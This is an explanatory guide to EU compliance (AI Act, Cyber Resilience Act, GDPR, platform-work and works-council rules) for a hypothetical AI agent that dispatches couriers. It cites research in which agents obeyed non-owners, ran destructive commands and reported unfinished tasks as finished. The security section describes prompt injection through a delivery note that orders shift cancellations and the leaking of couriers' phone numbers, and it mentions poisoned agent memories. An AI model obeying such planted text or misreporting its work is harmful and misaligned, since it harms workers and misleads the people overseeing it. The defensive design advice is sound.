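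| One case | The snapped chain and the rearranged shift | A week after the case closes |
| One user | Depot manager prefers short summaries | When the manager asks or leaves |

The agent shouldn't use the last compartment for every action. Suppose the depot manager once wrote, in a bad mood, that a certain courier shouldn't get the good routes. If the agent stored this as a personal preference, it could act on it for months. The AEPD advises separating what a user has taught the agent from the organisation's own memory, so that the agent ignores what the user taught it in actions the controller has marked as sensitive. The controller should mark assignments and suspension proposals as sensitive.

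Switching memory off also has to be a technical measure. The AEPD points out that telling an agent in a prompt to disregard stored information leaves the data in storage. Erasure must reach the agent's summaries of the original message and any search index built on those summaries. The vendor can test this by planting an invented fact about a fictitious courier, erasing it, and searching every store for traces of it.

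## Securing the agent and releasing updates

Strangers can also plant text where the agent will read it. Anyone who orders a parcel can write delivery notes on the delivery company's order form, and the agent reads each note when it plans a route.

### An order hidden in a delivery note

A customer could write "second floor, ring twice" in a delivery note and add a line telling the dispatch system to cancel tonight's remaining shifts in the district and text him the couriers' names and phone numbers. A human dispatcher would ignore the added line, but a language model may follow it, because it receives the vendor's instructions, the company's rules and the customer's note as one run of text and cannot reliably tell which parts are orders. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and the customer needs no password to do it. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) explains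 that the attacker embeds malicious instructions in content the agent processes, such as an email or a web page, and the agent then uses its own legitimate permissions to act against its user's intentions.

Nannini and colleagues do not accept the easiest defence, telling the model to ignore instructions in delivery notes, as a security control. The model may not comply, and an attacker whose first note fails can reword it and order another parcel. They cite an analysis of prompt injection which found that no existing defence is trustworthy, useful and fast at once. They also cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents with email, persistent memory and command-line access obeyed people who were not their owners and carried out destructive commands.

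The weakness also matters under the Cyber Resilience Act (text on EUR-Lex), which counts any "susceptibility" that a cyber threat can exploit as a vulnerability and bars manufacturers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The vendor can't fix the language model, which another company built, but it can make the weakness useless to an attacker. If a hidden instruction tells the model to cancel other people's shifts and the model has no means of doing so, the vendor can argue that the weakness isn't exploitable, because the act's definition requires that an attacker could use it "under practical operational conditions".

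### Limits that no text can change

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. Nannini and colleagues argue that for agents this limit has to be enforced outside the model, in the software that connects it to other systems. If the agent must not close accounts, that software should offer no function for closing them. The agent also should not be able to do more than the person behind the request could do alone. For example, it may cancel a courier's shift when she asks, because she may cancel it herself, but it should not be able to act on a cancellation request in a customer's delivery note, because customers may not cancel shifts.

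| Function | What the connecting software allows | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a delivery | Any courier on shift and below the hourly limit | Taking a courier out of the pool |
| Cancel a shift | At the courier's request, or with an hour's notice up to a daily limit | Any cancellation that began with a customer's text |
| Send a message | Couriers and customers of a current delivery | Any other recipient |
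| Look up a courier | Position, open deliveries, punctuality band | Phone number, home address, private messages |
| Propose a suspension | A draft for the manager | Closing the account |

The agent also needs a separate credential for each action, as Nannini and colleagues recommend. If it held standing passwords for the shift plan, the messaging system and the payroll, an attacker who redirected it once would reach all three. Before the agent assigns a delivery, a small conventional program checks that the courier is on shift and below the limit, then issues a credential for that assignment only. The log should record whether a person or the agent started the action. It should also record whether the database changed, because Shapira and colleagues found agents reporting unfinished tasks as finished.

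These measures are manageable for a product with a dozen known tools. Nannini and colleagues report that nobody sells the necessary infrastructure ready-made for a platform whose customers can connect hundreds of tools. The measures also do not stop every attack. A survey by Kim and colleagues, which Nannini and colleagues cite, found that current defences do not prevent harm that an agent does within its permitted scope. For example, a cleverly worded note might still move its sender's parcel to the front of the queue, which the company can probably accept.

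### The "rule of 2"

Some permissions are harmless separately and dangerous together. The Spanish data-protection authority, the AEPD, has adopted a "rule of 2" for this problem, Nannini and colleagues report. Without human oversight, an agent should not combine all three of these:

- processing untrusted input
- access to sensitive data
- autonomous action that affects people

The idea comes from the software developer Simon Willison, who described a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside world. An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from an agent that combines all three. On 31 October 2025, Meta published a version for agents that replaced outside communication with the broader "changing state". This change matters for the dispatch agent, because cancelling a courier's shift harms her even if no data leave the company. The AEPD later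 turned the engineering rule into a criterion for compliance with the GDPR.

The dispatch agent has all three properties, and nobody can approve 5,000 assignments a day, but the vendor can split the agent into two components. The first reads the delivery notes and fills in fixed fields, such as floor, door code and preferred time. It has no tools and no access to courier data. The second plans the work from those fields and the couriers' data but never receives the customer's text. An instruction hidden in a note can then do no more than put a wrong value in a field. If one note in a hundred did not fit the fields, a dispatcher would have to read 50 a day, which is feasible. The vendor should handle couriers' messages the same way, since a thief may be using the phone.

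The rule is a test for prompt injection but a poor measure of how much damage an agent could do. An agent that reads strangers' notes and can cancel shifts, but sees no sensitive data, complies with the rule. Without the daily limit on cancellations, it could still cancel every shift on the rota.

### One security assessment for two laws

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, which includes resisting outsiders who try to alter their use or performance. The Cyber Resilience Act has its own security requirements for products and for the way manufacturers handle vulnerabilities. Article 12 of that act connects the two. A high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if:

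1. the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements
2. the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet them too
3. the EU declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires

The European Union's 2026 amendment repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find. Mishcon de Reya omits the conditions, and Nannini and colleagues write that compliance with one law substitutes for compliance with the other. Both make the rule sound more lenient than it is. Under the third condition, the vendor still has to show that the agent withstands attacks specific to AI. The preamble on EUR-Lex names data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and adds risks to fundamental rights where they are relevant. The vendor avoids a second assessment and a second file but still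 has to meet the same security requirements. The rule doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, so the vendor must show separately that the agent assigns work correctly. A vendor that offers the agent only through a browser, outside the Cyber Resilience Act, can't use the rule.

The AI Act's assessment procedure normally takes precedence and covers the security requirements of both laws. For employment uses, that procedure is internal control, so the dispatch agent's vendor checks its own product once for both laws.

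If a high-risk system under internal control is also an "important" or "critical" product, and the Cyber Resilience Act prescribes a stricter procedure for it, that procedure applies to its cybersecurity and internal control applies to the rest. Important and critical products include password managers, firewalls and identity-management systems. Both procedures could apply to the IT helpdesk agent from the second section if its vendor sold it as installed software whose core function is managing access rights and also marketed it for ranking employees by their mistakes. An outside body might then have to examine its security, while the vendor itself assessed human oversight, logging and accuracy. The dispatch agent does not need the stricter procedure even if its vendor builds a login manager into the app, because only the core function of the whole product determines its category.

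### Two sets of unfinished standards

For the less sensitive class of important products, a vendor can avoid assessment by an outside body by fully applying harmonised standards, once they exist. The Commission has requested standards for the AI Act (M/613) and the Cyber Resilience Act (M/606). The European standards bodies accepted the second request, which covers 41 standards, in April 2025.

| Standard | Law | Stage or deadline |
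|---|---|---|
| Quality management (prEN 18286) | AI Act | Public enquiry ended in January 2026 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | AI Act | Publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |
| Cybersecurity of AI (prEN 18282) | AI Act | Working draft as of April 2026 |
| Principles of cyber resilience; handling of vulnerabilities | Cyber Resilience Act | Due 30 August 2026 |
| 26 standards for product categories, such as browsers | Cyber Resilience Act | Due 30 October 2026 |
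| 13 standards for general technical measures | Cyber Resilience Act | Due 30 October 2027 |

In late June 2026 the standards under both programmes were still drafts, according to Mishcon de Reya. The Commission still has to cite each standard after publication, which Nannini and colleagues expect to take six to twelve months. On that estimate, no vendor can rely on either set in December 2026, even if the standards bodies have met their deadlines since June.

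International standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI and ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing its impact are already available, but following them gives no presumption of conformity under EU law. Nannini and colleagues add that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people outside it.

Nannini and colleagues warned of a "standards-free zone" from mid-2026 to late 2027, in which duties under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act would apply without finished standards. The postponement has removed most of it, since only the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties apply before December 2027. The remaining problem is the short time for using the general technical standards, which are due in autumn 2027, 33 days before the AI Act's high-risk duties start and 42 days before the remaining Cyber Resilience Act duties.

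None of the 26 product standards is for AI agents. The working group at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, agreed to leave browsers with agent functions out of its browser standard. Nannini and colleagues explain that a standard should reflect established good practice, and that experience with agents is too short and the technology too unstable for that. This reasoning is sound, because a bad standard would give vendors a presumption of compliance they had not earned. For now, vendors have to use the general standards, which deal with conventional faults such as weak logins and poor encryption. The AI Act's cybersecurity standard should cover prompt injection, but a different committee is writing it, and nobody has published a table matching the two sets of requirements.

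The 2026 amendment obliges the Commission to request standards for joint compliance with the AI Act and the product laws listed in Annex I of that Act. The Cyber Resilience Act is not on that list, so this request does not help agent vendors.

### When a fix has to wait

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer should make security updates available without delay and, where technically feasible, separately from new functions. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A works agreement may also oblige the employer to consult staff again (see the next section), and no provision sets an order of priority among these duties.

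The outcome therefore depends on whether a change is substantial, which the two laws define slightly differently. The AI Act's definition covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan. The Cyber Resilience Act includes that condition only in its preamble, and compliance there means meeting that act's own product requirements. So the same update can be minor under one law and substantial under the other.

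#### A security patch

Suppose the vendor discovers that the agent's messaging tool accepts any phone number, and fixes this by limiting it to couriers and customers of current deliveries. According to the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble, a security update that lowers the risk and doesn't change the intended purpose is not a substantial modification, even if it changes functions to do so. The AI Act has no such passage, but this fix only removes an ability the agent should not have had, and it doesn't make the assignments less accurate or harder to oversee, so the vendor can release it the same day.

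A filter that discards suspicious messages is more difficult because it might also discard messages from couriers who mix two languages, and they would lose the shift changes they asked for. The filter is still a security fix under the Cyber Resilience Act, but it affects accuracy and may discriminate, so it could be a substantial modification under the AI Act unless the vendor had planned and tested for it. Where there is a choice, a fix that narrows permissions is better than one that filters messages by their wording. In an emergency, the vendor can switch off the affected tool and write the fix afterwards.

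The vendor should also keep security fixes separate from new features. Bundling a feature with a security patch doesn't make the feature a security update, so adding a new reliability score to a patch could leave the whole release waiting for an assessment. Phone users can normally postpone an app update, but the vendor changes the cloud service for every customer at once. The contract should allow security fixes to be applied immediately and let each customer decide when to turn on new functions.

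#### A new model from the supplier

The model company announces that it will retire the agent's language model in 30 days. The replacement writes better and evaluates couriers' messages slightly differently.

Under the AI Act, whether an update counts as a substantial modification depends largely on what the vendor planned in the original assessment. A sentence saying that models will change should not be enough, or every vendor would include one. A plan that sets the test cases, the limits and the person who decides is more convincing, because the assessment has then covered the conditions that any new model must meet. No court or authority has confirmed this reading. The act requires the Commission to issue guidance on substantial modification, but in April 2026 Nannini and colleagues found no timetable for it. Jenkins and colleagues list what evidence would justify recertifying an agent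 as an open research question.

The Commission's non-binding guidelines set a numerical threshold, but only for when a company that adapts a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a model itself. This happens if the company uses more than a third of the original training compute. The vendor could use a tiny fraction of that compute to change how the agent treats couriers.

Planning helps only a vendor that has carried out an assessment, and a vendor relying on the exemption for agents already on the market may not have done so. According to the AI Act's preamble, the significant design change that ends this exemption is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The first model swap after 2 December 2027 that affects compliance would therefore probably end the exemption, and the vendor would have 30 days to produce a complete assessment. If the swap also raised the cybersecurity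 risk, it could end the similar exemption under the Cyber Resilience Act.

If the employer's works agreement requires consultation, that may take longer than 30 days. Under the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble, a manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version may limit security updates to that version, provided customers can move to it free of charge and without extra costs. An employer that is still consulting could therefore be left running an old version that no longer gets security updates. The contract should oblige the vendor to keep repairing the old version until the consultation ends. If the old model becomes unavailable before then, the company can use the same nearest-courier rule that takes over when someone stops the agent.

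A supplier may also change a model without renaming it, so the vendor should specify the exact version and the notice period in its agreement with the supplier.

#### Gradual change through memory

In this case, the agent's behaviour changes without anyone releasing an update. Over several months, it stores notes about which couriers answer quickly and starts to offer them the evening jobs first. By spring, a courier who answers slowly because she cares for her father has lost a fifth of her income.

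Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change while an agent runs:

- Adaptation that the vendor foresaw, tested and documented is not a substantial modification.
- Continued training that alters the model itself may be one if the original assessment did not cover it.
- Emergent drift, such as memory that slowly shifts what the agent does, is the hardest to classify.

The Commission's *Blue Guide*, its general handbook on product rules, does not help much with drift. Under its test, as Nannini and colleagues summarise it, a substantial software change must alter the product's functions, type or performance in an unforeseen way, it must change the hazard or increase the risk, and the modified product must then reach the market or go into service. The test assumes that an update happens on a particular date, but the agent's notes accumulate daily without anyone putting the product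 on the market again.

Attacks can also work through the agent's memory. If the agent stores a hidden instruction from a delivery note as a "fact" about a customer, that instruction may affect assignments weeks later. Kim and colleagues describe poisoned memories that change behaviour only under specific conditions, so a test on the day of the attack might find nothing.

Nannini and colleagues recommend that vendors save versions of the agent's tool catalogue, memory and rules at fixed intervals, so that they can later compare its state on two dates and replay a decision. For an agent that manages workers, these snapshots conflict with the duty to erase personal data, because a fact the company deleted in March would remain in February's snapshot. The vendor can reduce the conflict by saving the agent's learned rules and statistics in full but personal entries only in coded form, and by applying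 every erasure to the snapshots too.

### Can a vendor lawfully sell an agent that drifts?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot be placed on the EU market under current law. They reason that a vendor can't show that an agent meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale unless it can detect when the agent's behaviour leaves the assessed range.

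The AI Act's original dates have been postponed, so until 2 December 2027 it does not stop a vendor from selling a dispatch agent whose behaviour drifts. An agent sold before then may stay exempt for years, because its memory can change its behaviour without changing its design. The delivery company using the agent has less freedom, since the GDPR already requires it to explain significant automated decisions, which it can hardly do if nobody knows how the agent's behaviour has changed.

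A vendor could also object that, under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes to a learning system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. Nannini and colleagues accept this, and their claim is only about drift that nobody can trace. Change as such is lawful, but a vendor that relies on a planned range still needs to know whether the agent has stayed within it. Article 12 also requires logs that help to identify substantial modifications, so a vendor whose logs could never reveal one would breach that article even if the agent had not drifted.

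The claim is therefore right for agents newly sold from December 2027, but it should apply to few well-designed products. "Untraceable" could mean that nobody can explain why the model chose one courier over another, which is true of most language models. It could also mean that nobody can measure whether the pattern of choices has changed, which is avoidable. The requirements make sense only on the second reading, since the standards, according to Nannini and colleagues, do not require identical outputs every time.

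A vendor cannot test every sequence of actions an agent might take. With eight tools and six steps, there are up to 262,144. The vendor can instead test the limits in the connecting software, which apply to every sequence, and measure the results.

### A change procedure with thresholds

The vendor and the delivery company can agree on one procedure for all three kinds of change. At release, the vendor records the model version, tools, rules and permitted types of memory, and measures the agent's normal results. It then sorts each change into one of four classes.

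| Class | Example | Before release | New assessment under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removing a tool or a recipient | Short test, same day | No |
| Planned change | A new model covered by the plan | Full test, then a week's trial in one depot | No, if every limit holds |
| Unplanned change | A new tool, a new kind of data, a new criterion for assigning work | Full test and legal review | Yes, unless the review shows that compliance and purpose are unaffected |
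| New purpose | Ranking employees for promotion | No release under the old assessment | Yes |

The full test uses 1,000 past situations in coded form and 300 delivery notes with hidden instructions. An attack counts as successful if a harmful action takes place, whatever the model wrote. If none of the 300 succeeds, the true success rate of similar attacks is probably below 1%. The test doesn't cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so the vendor should add new attacks every month.

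The limits below are starting values. No law sets them, and the vendor should adjust them to its own measurements.

| Measure | Normal | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assignments among the 1,000 test cases | 10 | 20 | No release |
| Successful attacks among 300 | 0 | 1 | No release |
| Wrong assignments in the weekly sample of 350 | 3 or 4 | 10 | Restore the previous version and investigate |
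| Lateness flags per week | 420 | Below 357 or above 483 | Find the cause within a week |
| Proposed suspensions in four weeks | 16 | 28 | Pause proposals and compare snapshots |
| Share of offers going to the busiest tenth of couriers | As measured at release | 3 percentage points more | Clear the learned memory and review the assignments |

Limits have to be wide enough that chance alone rarely triggers an alarm. With a normal error rate of 1%, a weekly sample would reach a limit of ten mistakes by chance about once in six years. If the error rate rose to 3%, the alarm would go off in about 60% of weeks. A snowstorm will push the lateness flags over their limit without any fault in the agent, so the response to an alarm is to look for the cause.

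When a limit is breached and the agent is the cause, a named person at the vendor decides within a fixed time whether the change is substantial and records the reasons. The delivery company receives a copy, because it may have duties to its staff even if the vendor decides no new assessment is needed.

The vendor should compare results with those measured at the last assessment, not with the previous week's. If the busiest couriers' share of offers grew by a quarter of a percentage point a week, no weekly change would look alarming, but the share would reach the limit after twelve weeks. For the same reason, only a new assessment may reset the normal values.

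## Assessing risks and consulting workers before launch

The vendor's measurements at release show how the dispatch agent behaves. Before the delivery company switches the agent on, it also has to assess what the agent could do to 500 people and involve their representatives while it can still change the plan. French courts have suspended AI tools at several employers that skipped this step.

### Five assessments

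The vendor has to carry out two assessments and the delivery company another two. A fifth applies only to certain deployers.

| Assessment | Who does it | What it adds | Who must see it | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | Delivery company | Whether each use of data is necessary; risks to people's rights | Workers' representatives on platforms; the data-protection authority if a high risk remains | In force |
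| Health and safety assessment (1989 framework directive; Platform Work Directive, Article 12) | Delivery company | Accidents, stress, physical strain | Safety representatives; the labour inspectorate | In force; platform rules depend on the country |
| Risk management (AI Act, Article 9) | Vendor | Foreseeable misuse; tests against limits set in advance | Market surveillance authority, on request | 2 December 2027 |
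| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | Some deployers | Groups affected, length and frequency of use, complaints | Market surveillance authority receives the results | 2 December 2027 |
| Cybersecurity risk assessment (Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13) | Vendor | Attackers and vulnerabilities | Market surveillance authority, on request | 11 December 2027 |

All five assessments describe the system, its purpose and the people it affects, and then set out what could go wrong and how to prevent it. They differ mainly in the kind of harm they cover.

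Under Article 8 of the Platform Work Directive, a platform must always carry out a data protection impact assessment for automated monitoring and decision-making systems, whereas an ordinary employer can argue about whether a tool is risky enough to need one. The platform must also seek the views of its workers, its couriers and their representatives, which the GDPR requires of other companies only "where appropriate". It must then give workers' representatives the finished assessment. If a high risk remains despite the planned safeguards, the company has to consult the data-protection authority, which has eight weeks to reply and may take six more.

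The fundamental rights assessment applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that planned its porters' shifts with the dispatch agent would need one. The delivery company normally would not, although this is less certain for a firm that delivers letters under a state contract. Under the 2026 amendment, a deployer may answer a question by referring to or copying the relevant parts of its data protection assessment, and the AI Office must develop a questionnaire that allows for this.

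Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the vendor may also include its security assessment in the risk assessment required by another EU law, in this case the AI Act.

### Building one file

The company and the vendor can keep a single file with five parts:

1. a description of the agent, taken from the inventory of its actions, data, connections and affected people
2. a register in which each risk appears once, with the laws it concerns
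3. a short conclusion for each law, which refers to the register
4. security details, such as attacks that succeeded in testing
5. the representatives' comments and the company's answers

The security details need to be kept separate from the data protection assessment because workers' representatives receive all of it, and as few people as possible should see a list of attacks that work.

Part of the register might look like this:

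| Risk | Assessments | Safeguard | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival times that only the fastest riders can meet | Health and safety; AI Act | Plan with typical speeds, not the best ones | Vendor |
| A hidden instruction in a delivery note exposes phone numbers | Data protection; AI Act; Cyber Resilience Act | No access to phone numbers | Vendor |
| Evening jobs drift towards couriers who answer quickly | Data protection; AI Act | Monthly comparison of offers | Delivery company |
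| Messages distract couriers in traffic | Health and safety; AI Act | Hold messages until the rider stops | Vendor |
| The manager approves suspensions without reading them | Data protection; AI Act | Call to the courier; practice cases | Delivery company |

The assessment should rank risks by the harm to workers, whereas many corporate risk registers rank them by cost to the company. A wrongful suspension might cost the company €300 in compensation but cost the courier a month's rent.

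The vendor has to supply much of the content. As a processor, it must help with the data protection assessment, and from December 2027 the company must use the vendor's instructions when writing one. The company still has to draw its own conclusions, because only it knows its depots and staff.

### Accidents and stress

The 1989 framework directive requires employers to assess health and safety risks and to consult workers about how new technology will affect them. The Platform Work Directive also requires platforms to assess whether their automated systems create risks of accidents, psychosocial strain or ergonomic problems, and forbids them to use those systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers.

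If the agent learned its arrival times from the fastest riders, at 20 km/h, it would allow nine minutes for a three-kilometre delivery. A courier riding at 15 km/h needs twelve minutes, so after ten deliveries they would be half an hour behind and would have collected lateness flags. They would be tempted to jump red lights to catch up. Aloisi and De Stefano cite a Eurofound study that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with more job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. The association doesn't prove that monitoring caused these problems, but it is reason enough to ask couriers about them before launch and again three months later.

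Article 12 of the directive protects only employed platform workers. ETUC (2026) wants health and safety rights for everyone who works through a platform, whenever they are working. The delivery company should still apply the same speed limits and message rules to all 500 people, because it would be hard to defend an agent that sent self-employed couriers through the same streets faster than employed ones.

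### Testing for discrimination

Under the EU's equality directives, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it puts people at a particular disadvantage because of their sex, ethnic origin, religion, age, disability or sexual orientation and the employer cannot justify it. Once a worker establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that if employees couldn't understand a pay system and women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. A company whose agent gives one group fewer deliveries, for reasons nobody can explain, could face the same burden.

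A court in Bologna ruled on a similar system in December 2020. Deliveroo's software ranked riders partly by reliability and deducted points if they cancelled a booked session late or failed to log in. The software treated a rider on strike like one who simply hadn't turned up. The court found this discriminatory because the company had chosen to ignore the reasons for absence.

To find such effects, a company has to know who belongs to which group, but the GDPR generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health, union membership or sexual orientation. The prohibition does not cover sex or age, so the company can start with those. Suppose 100 of the 500 people are women, and the company lists the 100 people who received the fewest offers per hour. By chance, about 20 of those listed would be women. If 32 or more are women, which would happen by chance less than once in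 500 tests, the company should look for the criterion responsible, such as a punctuality score that counts late log-ins at school pick-up time.

The comparison is much weaker for small groups. If 20 people have declared a disability and the agent treats everyone alike, an average of four of them would be on the list, but seven or more would appear by chance in about one test in twelve.

#### What the 2026 amendment allows

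The AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems express permission to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. In the new Article 4a, the European Parliament and Council extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. The processing must be strictly necessary, and all of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.
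- The company limits reuse of the data, protects them with measures such as coding, and documents who has access.
- No other party receives or sees them.
- The company deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed them.

Deployers may run such tests under Article 4a but don't have to. Mondaq reports that the EU's data-protection authorities wanted to allow them only where the risk of harm from bias was sufficiently serious. The final text has no such threshold. It does require that the bias be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

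The ban on sharing causes a practical problem because testing needs both the vendor's knowledge of the software and the delivery company's knowledge of its workforce. It is unclear whether a vendor acting as processor counts as another party. The safe solution is for the vendor to supply a test program that one authorised employee runs on the company's own computers, so the vendor sees only totals.

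A platform's agent may not infer such traits from names or messages, so the company would have to ask people, using a voluntary questionnaire that never reaches the agent.

The conditions suggest that the vendor should first rerun past situations with only the courier's name or language changed, which requires no sensitive data. If the assignment changes, the agent has a fault. This test would miss other patterns, such as Muslim couriers losing availability points because they log off for Friday prayers. The company should then compare results for women and men, and for older and younger couriers, and use the questionnaire only if complaints or the other results point to a problem.

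### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, the vendor must design the agent so that people learn by first contact that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The 2026 amendment did not postpone this duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS.

The dispatch agent writes fluently enough that customers and new couriers can't be expected to notice it isn't a person. Its first message should state that an automated system is writing and explain how to reach a person. Signing messages with the depot manager's name would undermine that disclosure. If the manager takes over partway through a conversation, the app should label each message with its sender. Otherwise, a courier may think the manager made the agent's promise of a free weekend.

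Article 9 of the Platform Work Directive requires the platform to give couriers, and everyone else who works through it, a concise written explanation of the systems that affect them, no later than their first working day. Before selection starts, the platform must also give applicants one covering any system used in recruitment.

### Whom the company must inform and whom it must consult

From December 2027, Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at work. It does not require employers to consult them, which would mean discussing the decision with them before making it.

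The duty to consult comes from other laws. A general EU directive of 2002 covers decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in how work is organised, in firms with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20, depending on the country. Article 13 of the Platform Work Directive expressly covers decisions to introduce automated monitoring or decision-making systems or to change their use substantially. Workers' representatives may choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay, as long as the cost is proportionate. The delivery company would therefore have to pay if all its employees worked in one country, but not if 150 worked in each of two countries.

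Where employees have no representatives, the platform must inform them directly in writing. Representatives of the self-employed couriers, if national law recognises any, can see the data protection assessment and the description of the systems. They have no right to consultation or to a paid expert, but the company can still invite them to take part. Platforms must also give couriers a private channel to communicate with each other and with representatives, and may not read it. Representatives can therefore use it to collect honest answers for the assessment.

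### Germany: the works council has to agree

A German works council can block the dispatch agent, because the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the council's agreement before introducing technical equipment "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts have long read "designed" to mean "able". Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a paper from an employers' association, accepts that a theoretical ability is enough, so most AI systems at work need the council's agreement. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* gives the example of Microsoft Copilot's meeting minutes, which show who said what.

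Because the agent also sets shifts, the council has a say over the start and end of the working day. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) describes another right, over guidelines for selecting staff, which applies for instance when AI filters employees for redundancy. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides, and an employer that goes ahead on its own risks an injunction. When the council has to assess AI, German law treats an expert as necessary, and the employer pays for the expert.

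A works council in Hamburg lost the best-known case on AI. It represented staff at a global maker of medical technology and asked the labour court for a temporary injunction against ChatGPT (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The employer had let staff use the tool voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense. Bird & Bird reports that the court refused on 16 January 2024 because it saw no risk of surveillance in voluntary use through a browser. The ruling doesn't help the delivery company, whose couriers cannot opt out of the agent and whose managers see its records.

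Couriers may have difficulty electing a council. The Hugo Sinzheimer Institut (2026) quotes Federal Labour Court decisions of 28 January 2026 that allow workers who receive their jobs mainly through an app to elect a separate council for a location only if that location is an establishment, or an independent part of one, with its own organisation. An agent that takes over shift planning from local managers could therefore weaken a depot's claim to its own council.

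These talks usually produce a works agreement, which can't legalise unlawful data processing. The Court of Justice held in *K GmbH* (C-65/23, 2024) that such agreements must respect the GDPR's general rules. The guide to works agreements from the digital industry association Bitkom, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), covers employment law, data protection, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive together. An agreement on the dispatch agent should cover all four too.

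The agreement should also say how involved the council is in each class of change under the vendor's procedure. A restriction could require only notice to the council, while for a planned change the council could get the test results and a week to object. Unplanned changes, such as a new criterion for assigning work, should always require new negotiations.

### France: the works council must have its say first

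In French companies with at least 50 employees, the works council gives an opinion on new technology and on any technique that allows the employer to monitor staff. The employer must wait for the opinion but does not have to follow it. Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation* estimates the delay at one month, or two if the council appoints an expert.

CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* notes that judges have mostly sided with works councils on the duty to consult, but less clearly on the right to an expert.

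| Date and court | Tool | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025, Nanterre | New AI tools in a trial phase | Suspended | The trial already amounted to a first use |
| 15 July 2025, Créteil | Generative AI at a press group | Suspended | Likely effect on working conditions |
| 29 January 2026, Nanterre | Skills software at CS Group | Suspended | New uses of the data, and the whole workforce affected |
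| 10 February 2026, Paris | Copilot 365 | No consultation needed | Short voluntary trial with little effect on work |
| 21 May 2026, Paris Court of Appeal | Editorial assistant at a media company | Suspended | New to the company, even if common elsewhere |

In the earliest case, the employer thought it had to inform the works council but not consult it. According to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, the council sued in June 2024 and the company opened a consultation that September. The ruling came eight months after the lawsuit, while a consultation with an expert normally takes two.

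In *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre ordered CS Group, an IT company with 2,241 employees, to open a consultation and suspend the launch of two new programs. They were to replace one in which staff in two business units recorded their skills and generated CVs. The company argued that the old program already used AI and that the new ones merely continued it. The judge accepted that the old program used AI and that the functions were much the same, but ruled against the company because the new tools would cover all employees, management had described their adoption as "inevitable", and their data would feed into annual appraisals and the choice of people for projects. Each order carried a penalty of €500 a day for up to 90 days, starting a month after service, so defying both would have cost at most €90,000.

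By contrast, CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* reports that the Paris judge did not consider Copilot 365 an important project, because employees could choose whether to take part in a four-month trial and the tool had no effect on specific tasks, jobs or the organisation of work. The judge added that higher productivity is not in itself a danger to health.

The media company's case is less favourable to employers. Its AI editorial assistant transcribed recordings, corrected texts and suggested headlines. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) explains that the company still had a duty to consult, even though some employees had already been using AI tools on their own initiative. The court in Créteil had likewise called AI a new technology, according to CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*.

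These cases depend more on how the software affects people's work than on how new it is. The dispatch agent would fail on every point that counted in Copilot's favour, because it assigns specific tasks, nobody can opt out of it, and its records lead to warnings. A one-month trial at one depot still wouldn't be voluntary, so the company should consult workers before it starts.

### Consultation, bargaining and the cost of delay

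Unions want more than consultation. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), by TUAC, the unions' advisory body at the OECD, draws on a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. On average, 79% of the European firms surveyed used algorithmic management tools. TUAC objects that the 63% of firms that report consulting about these tools mainly consult managers, and it calls for collective bargaining. ETUC wants to extend the platform rules on algorithmic management to all workers and let them use a data expert when exercising any of those rights. The planned Quality Jobs Act might take up some of these proposals.

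Employers object to the delay, the experts' fees and the uncertainty over trials. An expert who worked for 15 days at €1,200 a day would cost the delivery company €18,000, or €60 per employee, which is affordable for a system that directs the whole workforce. The two months' delay matters less because the company can use the time for assessments it has to write anyway. Updates are a bigger problem, since repeating the procedure for every new language model would make the agent unusable in practice. Agreeing in advance on classes of change largely solves this problem.

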